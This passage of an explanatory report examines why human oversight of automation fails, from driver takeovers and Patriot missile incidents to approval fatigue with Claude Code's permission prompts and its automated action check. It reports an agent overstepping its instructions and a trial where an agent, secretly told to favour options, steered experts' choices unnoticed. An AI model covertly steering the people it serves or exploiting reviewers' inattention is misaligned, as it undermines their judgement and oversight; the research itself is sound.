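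Grasping the wheel is a single, well-practised movement that a beep can trigger. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly varied between traffic situations, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex. To understand the traffic, the driver has to glance several times and combine what each glance shows. A car in the mirror matters only if it is catching up and the driver needs to move into its lane. Looking in the mirror is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a driver can look without understanding, or understand the road ahead without looking behind.

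The participants in the Department for Transport study rarely checked their mirrors after the request to take over. Of those who had been playing Tetris on a phone, only 12% at University College London fully stopped and put it away when they took over, compared with 83% at Loughborough University. The Loughborough group had only 24 people, and they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, which may have prompted them to put the phone down first.

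Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not have caused the crashes, because a sudden danger can produce both a quick response and a crash. Sekadakis and Yannis also found longer takeover times for urgent requests and shorter ones in heavy traffic, while the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases.

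Wang and Zhou recorded 16,446 takeovers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. For these, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the low point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. The takeover did not necessarily cause the danger, since drivers may have taken over because the gap was already shrinking, and brakes need time to work, but it did not immediately end the danger.

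### The Patriot's 15 seconds

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe three incidents in 2003 in which the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, endangered friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning of a hostile radar and fired a missile at it in self-defence. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery that was aiming at the F-16. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission.

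The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it launches unless an operator vetoes (levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale). According to Cummings and colleagues, crews typically left it in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to object. The radar could show false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby, so the operator had to work out whether a target was real and, if so, whether it was friendly, which could mean contacting someone else. Cummings and colleagues consider 15 seconds too short for this.

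An incoming missile flying at one kilometre a second covers 15 kilometres in 15 seconds. An operator who is still checking after that time could cause the loss of a friendly aircraft in automatic mode, or let a real attack through in semi-automatic mode. Designers can therefore choose which error a slow answer will cause, but the choice does not give the operator more time.

Lack of time was one of several problems for the crews. After the investigations, the US Army admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic mode were unclear and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft on their screens. A better-trained crew might have used the 15 seconds better, but it would still have had to make any call to check a target's identity within that time.

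Faster weapons leave people less time to decide. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) discuss hypersonic weapons, for which that time approaches zero. They argue that people should actively approve a system's actions except when almost no time is left, but they offer no data on how short the time must be for the exception to apply.

### One person supervising several machines

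A person who can answer one machine in time may not be able to answer ten. Researchers who study the control of several robots or drones call the number that one person can manage the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator must then spend on it. In its simplest form, the formula is:

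number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the operator can attend to four other machines before the first needs help again, for a total of 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 machines.

This assumes that the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and colleagues added waiting time because operators often do not:

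number supervised = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has lost awareness of it and does not know that it needs help. In the second case, it can wait even when the operator is free. If the average wait is 15 seconds, the operator in the example can supervise only 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3 machines.

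The formula counts the time a machine spends waiting as time the operator spends working. That makes sense if the machine does damage while it waits, because the operator then needs time in reserve. The formula is too pessimistic for machines that can stop safely.

Machines that need less attention do not necessarily solve the problem. If the neglect time rises to 300 seconds and no machine ever waits for help, the formula gives 300 / 15 + 1 = 21 machines. But someone watching 21 machines will probably take longer to notice that one needs help. If the average wait rises to 60 seconds, the number falls to 300 / (15 + 60) + 1 = 5, no more than the original formula gave for the less capable machines.

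Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether the pace of work was slow or fast. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. These limits appeared even though the people in the studies gave only high-level instructions and did not control the missiles or aircraft manually. Cummings and colleagues note that the results apply to a narrow range of tasks, so 16 is not a general limit.

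### How queues build up

Fan-out calculations also don't account for several machines needing help at once, but queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can. Suppose a reviewer can clear three requests a minute on average, and both the arrival of requests and the time each one takes vary at random. In the standard model, the average time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's answer, in minutes, is 1 / (3 − arrivals per minute).

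| Arrivals per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1 minute | 2 |
| 2.8 | 93% | 5 minutes | 14 |
| 2.95 | 98% | 20 minutes | 59 |

A 40% increase in arrivals, from 2 to 2.8 a minute, makes the delay five times as long. The reviewer still spends an average of 20 seconds on each request, and the rest of the delay is waiting. The reviewer needs spare time to catch up when several requests arrive together, but at 2.8 arrivals a minute only 7% of the time is spare. The reviewer cannot get ahead during quiet moments, because the next requests have not arrived yet.

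Making every review take exactly 20 seconds would help, but not enough. The average time to an answer at 2.8 arrivals a minute would be about 2 minutes 40 seconds, still four times as long as at 2 a minute. Above three arrivals a minute, the backlog keeps growing. At four a minute, about 60 requests are waiting after an hour, and the next one waits 20 minutes.

### Too many AI agents to review

AI agents can overload a reviewer in the same way, since it is much easier to start another agent than to find another qualified reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

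Adding a few agents can sharply increase the time a reviewer takes to answer. In an invented example, each agent sends a request every five minutes on average and continues other parts of its task while it waits, and the reviewer can clear three requests a minute on average. Ten agents send two requests a minute, and the average wait for an answer is one minute. Fourteen agents send 2.8 a minute, and the average wait rises to five minutes. With fifteen, requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, and the backlog tends to grow without limit. A reviewer who copes easily with ten agents might not expect four more to cause such long delays.

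The consequences depend on what the agents do while they wait for an answer. If they go ahead unless the reviewer objects within two minutes, and the reviewer takes the requests in order, the answer comes too late for about 14% of requests with ten agents and 67% with fourteen. With fourteen agents, the reviewer may judge every request correctly and still not influence most of them.

Agents that stop until they get an answer do nothing without approval, but they lose a lot of time. Suppose there are thirty agents, each works for five minutes before it needs an answer, and the reviewer can clear only three requests a minute. Each agent then spends about half its time waiting. This gives the agents' owner a reason to let them act without an answer, and the reviewer a reason to read less carefully.

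Adding people is a simple remedy for an overloaded queue, but it doesn't extend a short deadline. When 2.8 requests arrive each minute, a second equally fast reviewer cuts the average time to an answer from five minutes to about 26 seconds. Extra operators at a Patriot battery could have shared the checks, but they would still have had only 15 seconds.

Fewer, larger requests from agents do not necessarily help, because each takes longer to review. If an agent works alone for an hour and its output takes 30 minutes to check, the simple fan-out formula allows 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 agents per reviewer. Corrections also come later, so an agent that makes a mistake ten minutes into the hour may build another fifty minutes of work on it before the reviewer sees it.

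## The view that people stop checking a machine that is usually right

An operator who has all the information and plenty of time can still miss an error by not checking. Suppose the reactor's controller proposes opening the cooling valve while a light on the panel shows that the cooling pump has stopped. The operator has ten minutes to decide but, having approved the same proposal hundreds of times without trouble, approves it again without looking at the light. On this view, the machine's good record causes the lapse, because each correct decision gives the operator another reason not to check the next one.

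Researchers describe such lapses with three overlapping terms. The vigilance decrement is a decline, over time spent watching, in the share of rare signals that people detect. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion, or assuming that nothing is wrong because it gave no alert, despite other available evidence. A ship's lookout can suffer a vigilance decrement without any automation, but complacency and bias require a machine that does part of the work.

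### Watching for rare signals

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, recounts that the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why operators of its airborne radar were missing German submarines. Mackworth designed a laboratory task, published in 1948, in which people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for more than two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

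A radar operator may start to miss more submarines because they have become worse at telling an echo from noise, or because they can still tell the two apart but want stronger evidence before reporting a submarine. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person distinguishes signals from noise, and the threshold is how much evidence they need before reporting a signal.

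*The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, describes how Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, classified the studies available around 1970. More than ten had found no loss of sensitivity. In two by Broadbent and Gregory, the watchers had instead raised their thresholds for reporting a signal. A series of studies using one particular clock test did find a loss of sensitivity, so whether sensitivity falls seems to depend on the task. Watchers may raise their thresholds because they have learned that signals are rare, not because they are tired.

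### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

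After about 20 minutes, people working with a routine of constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people working with one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very well whether or not the reliability varied.

Tiredness from watching doesn't easily explain this, because it should have affected people who only watched at least as much. A better explanation is that people with several tasks give their attention to the ones that seem to need it, and steering always does. The constant condition also included automation that was consistently poor, so people may become complacent even about a machine without a good record. They seem to stop checking a machine once they think they know how it behaves, and they can't reach that point if it changes every ten minutes.

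### Following the machine against the evidence

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied two kinds of error that a decision aid can cause. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not announce it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

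They published their best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students did a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

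| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused. The overall result would justify keeping the aid, but not relying on the students to catch its mistakes.

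*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives two explanations for such errors. People may use the machine's advice as a shortcut to avoid the effort of checking, or they may trust the machine too much. Skitka's students underrated their aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, yet they followed roughly two thirds of the wrong ones. That favours the shortcut explanation, although trust also played some part, since students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. So did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the task.

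Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. An operator who never looks at the pump light shows weak bias, and one who sees the light but assumes it must be faulty shows strong bias. Only the weak form is a failure to check. Skitka could not tell the two apart from button presses, because a student who ignored a gauge and one who disbelieved it pressed the same button.

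Professionals make these errors too. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist displayed a wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A later study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. People in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh were busy with other tasks, but a review by Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks such as reading scans for cancer.

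The term is easy to apply too widely. Jovchevski and colleagues list the 2003 Patriot missile incidents among the most tragic results of this tendency, but they also hold that the term does not cover errors where the operator had no reasonable chance to verify the machine's output. The Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to object, so they arguably had no such chance. People can also make the opposite error and reject a machine's good advice after seeing it make a mistake.

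### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

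The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also programmed it not to brake in an emergency if that could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

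The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The operator last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

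Lack of time does not explain this crash well. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. That is a short time, since drivers in the studies pooled by Zhang and colleagues took 2.72 seconds on average. But those drivers had often been doing something else, whereas this operator's job was to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel. Lack of information does not explain the crash either, because the street was lit and nothing blocked the view.

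The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

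Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, objects to this verdict in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that so many routine laps made the loss of vigilance inevitable, and that "automation complacency" is folk psychology that blames the operator's state of mind. Dekker and Hollnagel made the same complaint about the term in general. Green is right that a company should expect attention to fail in such a job. But "inevitable" is too strong for a decision to stream a show, which is different from losing focus after an hour of empty road. Nobody can tell from one crash how much of the behaviour came from the job and how much from the person without knowing how many other operators did the same, which Uber could have found out from its own recordings.

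### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents have a similar job. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and until August 2026 it did so by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the result, which is that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

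Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one command in 2,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.95%. To find out whether users are checking, a researcher has to slip in a command they should refuse.

In a trial published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if approved.

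Anthropic put the same commands through its automated check. The check is an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated check caught it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

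| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Even in the early group,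 about five in six people approved a clearly dangerous command before fatigue had much time to build up.

### How far the trial's result carries

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as they would at work. They were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the disk. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a study would not let them do real damage. But being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual. The trial therefore gives a good estimate of how paid testers treat prompts in somebody else's project, but a much rougher estimate of how developers treat them when their own company's database is at risk.

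Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it published the trial to support making the automated check the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the examples Anthropic had used to build the check, the 89% figure would overstate how well the check works. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. The choice of commands matters less for the testers' score, because people who read the prompts should have recognised any clearly dangerous command.

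The announcement's most serious omission is the trial's false-alarm rate, meaning the share of safe commands that the testers or the check refused. A reviewer who refuses every prompt catches all the dangerous ones, and one who refuses 13.6% at random catches about 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The best available substitute for the check's rate is the earlier test, in which it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. If the version in the trial had a rate close to that, its lead over the testers did not come from blocking indiscriminately. Without the testers' own rate, readers cannot tell how much of their 13.6% came from detecting danger and how much from occasional refusals unrelated to it.

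In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour. However, he points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic had written that switching to the earlier version was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, though the trial suggests that few people do.

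### When it makes sense not to check

A person who checks a machine less as it improves may be acting sensibly, because checking takes time and, when errors are rare, most of that time goes on things that were fine. The word "complacency" implies a fault, and by definition it applies only to operators who check less than the machine's failure rate justifies. A missed error is not enough to show that an operator was complacent.

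Signal detection theory has a rule for how suspicious a reviewer should be. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the command were dangerous with how likely it would be if the command were safe. The reviewer should refuse when the ratio of the two is above a threshold, β:

β = (P(safe) / P(dangerous)) × ((V(approval) + C(false alarm)) / (V(catch) + C(miss)))

P(safe) and P(dangerous) are the shares of safe and dangerous commands the reviewer sees. V(approval) is the benefit of approving a safe command, and C(false alarm) is the loss from refusing one. V(catch) is the benefit of refusing a dangerous command, and C(miss) is the loss from approving one. The rule follows from weighing the two possible mistakes. Refusing a dangerous command is better than approving it by V(catch) + C(miss), while refusing a safe command is worse than approving it by V(approval) + C(false alarm). The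 threshold is the point at which the first amount, multiplied by the probability that the command is dangerous, equals the second, multiplied by the probability that it is safe.

Suppose that, compared with the correct decision, refusing a safe command loses the user $1 and approving a dangerous one loses the user $1,000. If one command in 2,000 is dangerous, β is 1,999 × 1/1,000, or about 2, so the reviewer should refuse any command that looks at least twice as typical of dangerous commands as of safe ones. If only one in 20,000 is dangerous, β rises to about 20, and the reviewer should approve a command that just met the old threshold for refusal.

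The table shows how this affects a reviewer who follows the rule perfectly. It assumes that the reviewer's impression of a command's danger follows a bell curve, and that dangerous commands look worse than safe ones by two standard deviations on average (d′ = 2).

| Share of commands that are dangerous | β | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.2 | 96% | 42% |
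| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 74% | 9% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 200 | 5% | 0.01% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. If dangerous commands are rare enough and hard enough to recognise, the best policy can therefore be one that catches only 5% of them. A raised threshold could explain some of the missed signals in the vigilance experiments in the same way.

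This explanation accounts for Anthropic's trial less easily, because the commands there were clearly dangerous. If the gap were four standard deviations instead of two, a reviewer following the rule would still catch about 89% of dangerous commands when only one command in 20,000 was dangerous. People who read such a command and weighed it sensibly should have refused it far more often than the testers did. Most of the testers probably did not read the command, or did not care what happened in a test environment.

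Whether to read at all is a separate decision, with its own costs. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, so that a dangerous one appears every 10 working days on average. The catch rates from the trial would then have these results:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Stops one dangerous command every | Lets one through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13.6% | 74 days | 12 days |
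| Automated check | 89% | 11 days | 91 days |

The developer approves nearly 15,000 prompts for each dangerous one they stop. Approving a prompt without reading it does no harm 1,999 times out of 2,000, so experience keeps reinforcing the belief that reading is unnecessary. If the developer's catch rate fell to the 5% that Anthropic found after 50 prompts and stayed there, they would stop one dangerous command every 200 working days.

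Reading each prompt carefully for 10 seconds would take the developer about 33 minutes a day, or five and a half hours for each dangerous command. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $560 per dangerous command. If the damage from one typically costs $200 to repair, the developer is better off clicking "approve" and repairing it afterwards. If it typically costs $5,000, reading the prompts is worth the time, even though it will still feel pointless on most days.

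The calculation should also include false alarms. Anthropic built the earlier version of its check in two stages, a fast filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, which would be about 17 wrong refusals a day for this developer. Adding the slower review cut false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions, or less than one a day, but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones. Even at a 0.4% false alarm rate, a check with the trial's 89% catch rate would refuse about nine safe commands for every dangerous one it stopped, so a person reviewing each refusal would again see mostly safe commands.

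Inattention is easiest to defend as rational when the person who skips the check also bears the harm from an error. In Tempe, the operator was watching a show while the pedestrian bore nearly all of the risk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the operator could reasonably expect nothing to go wrong on any one lap. Similarly, when a developer approves a command that leaks customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers. Including their losses in C(miss) lowers the best threshold and makes more reading worthwhile, but the developer may never bear those losses.

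Some people also check less than their own beliefs about the machine warrant. The students in Skitka's study thought that nearly a fifth of their aid's instructions were wrong, and a reliable gauge or map was on the same screen. They were busy with a joystick task, so even a glance took some attention, but having the aid did not make them measurably better at that task. If an operator believes that the machine errs that often and can check it that easily, the rarity of its errors does not justify following it blindly.

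## The view that the human adds little the machine has not already supplied

On this view, an operator can check every proposal carefully and still not change the result, because they lack independent information. For example, a reactor operator might approve a valve change after reading the same thermometer and applying the same rule as the controller. More time or effort would help only if the controller had made an arithmetic mistake.

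Even an operator with separate information may add little. If the machine is far more accurate, the operator may do best to follow it nearly every time. An operator who hears the machine's argument first may also never form a separate opinion.

### How to measure a person's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and about 3.3 bits for something that happens one time in ten. Entropy is the average surprise. For a choice between two actions, one of which has probability p, it is:

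H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If both actions are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If one has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because the action taken is usually the expected one. If one action is certain, the entropy is zero.

The human share is then:

human share = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system finally carries out. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z for someone who knows only how often each action occurs. H(Z | machine) is the average uncertainty that remains if they also know everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. Douer and Meyer assume that only the human can cause this remaining uncertainty.

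Suppose the reactor's controller recommends opening the valve half the time and cutting the feed the other half. If the operator always follows the recommendation, anyone who knows it can predict the action, and the human share is 0. If the operator ignores the recommendation and acts on something unrelated to the controller's readings, the recommendation doesn't help predict the action, and the share is 1. An operator who reverses one in ten recommendations of each kind has a share of 0.47.

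Douer and Meyer call this ratio responsibility, but only in the causal sense. Operators can have full authority to override a machine and full legal liability for what it does, while their share of causal responsibility is close to zero. In an example Douer and Meyer take from Horowitz and Scharre, an operator in an isolated room presses a button to authorise a weapon to fire whenever a light comes on. The operator is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire unless the button is pressed, but contributes nothing to the choice of target because the light is the only information available.

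The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular accident. It also assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way throughout, which is not true of someone who is learning or getting tired, and it does not account for how long decisions take. In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon system, the human share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or may only veto it, because the operator makes a deliberate choice either way, which would not be true of an operator who had left the room.

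### The quality-control experiments

In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. An automated aid classified each item, turning a small square red for defective or green for good. The student then accepted or rejected the item and found out at once whether that was correct. Students lost more points for accepting a defective item than for rejecting a good one.

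Douer and Meyer set the students' ability by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Half of the students could judge about 69% of items correctly without help, and the other half about 87%. Each student worked with two aids in turn, one right about 69% of the time and the other about 87%. The researchers compared the students' actual share with that of an ideal inspector who knew how good the aid was and combined its signal with the rectangle's length in the best possible way.

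| Student | Aid | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students' share fell when the aid was better and rose when the students were better, as the model predicts. The biggest gap is in the second row, where less accurate students with a more accurate aid should have followed it nearly every time but kept relying on their own judgement. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their ability compared with the aid's.

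People can still have a lot to do when the machine is accurate. In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used two versions of the more accurate aid. One version weighed missed defects against false alarms as the students' scoring did. Douer and Meyer set the other to miss as few defects as possible, so it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. Only about half of its red signals were right, and the students had to judge which. Their measured share of the decision was 85% with this version, compared with 43% with the one that matched their scoring. Designers who set a machine to avoid misses at the expense of more false alarms therefore also leave more of the decision to its operator, who may not be good at it.

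Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had contributed. Across the six combinations of student and aid in the two experiments, the average rating and the average measured share had a correlation of 0.94. Less accurate students, for example, rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with the more accurate aid and 4.3 with the less accurate one. These ratings show that people can tell when they contribute more, but a score of 2.5 out of 7 cannot be converted into a percentage. Six averages are also weak evidence of how well any one student judged their own part.

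This judgement was unusually easy to make because the aid gave only a colour, with no reasons, and the students learned after every item whether they had been right. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed, so people who misjudge a machine could also misjudge their own contribution.

### Separating agreement from copying

A low share does not prove that a person copied the machine. Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time and an expert who never looks at its output is always right, so they agree on 99% of decisions. If both answers are equally common, the expert's share is 0.08, the same as for someone who copies the machine but presses the wrong button one time in a hundred. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the machine's recommendation independently of the right answer and see whether the person's choice changes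 with it.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with a coin flip in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026 along with a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*. They were testing the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves.

Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data used Claude Code to study a farm advice service run by a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or close it, and had set a threshold of a 3–4% gain in productivity without defining productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions the analysts had to make, each of which had two defensible answers.

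| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
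| Recommendation | Extend the service | Close it |

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial. That was enough to move the estimate across the board's threshold.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Instructions that the participants did not know about told the agent which side to take, but also to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

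### What the analysts chose and how they explained it

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist.

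The agent's leaning had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what their agent favoured, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 7% of such trials if the leaning had no effect (p = 0.069). The agent may still have influenced the recommendation in other ways. In an unplanned analysis, the coin flips for the agent's leanings correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could reject the agent's opinion about the service and still reach the agent's conclusion through choices about farms and weights.

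When they later explained their choices, 77% of the participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any explanation, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures are less damning than they may seem, because someone who accepts a good argument can honestly give it as their reason without mentioning where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. But a client reading such an explanation would take it for the analyst's own judgement, when a coin flip had probably decided the matter.

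People also failed to notice outside influence long before there were AI agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but while the students admitted this, the professionals largely denied it and credited their own judgement. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar effect from biased autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types. In the study it describes, the suggestions shifted people's views on social issues, often without their awareness.

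KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, compares the agent to the first person in a meeting to name a number, which anchors the rest of the discussion. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of these participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change.

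### Limits of the trial

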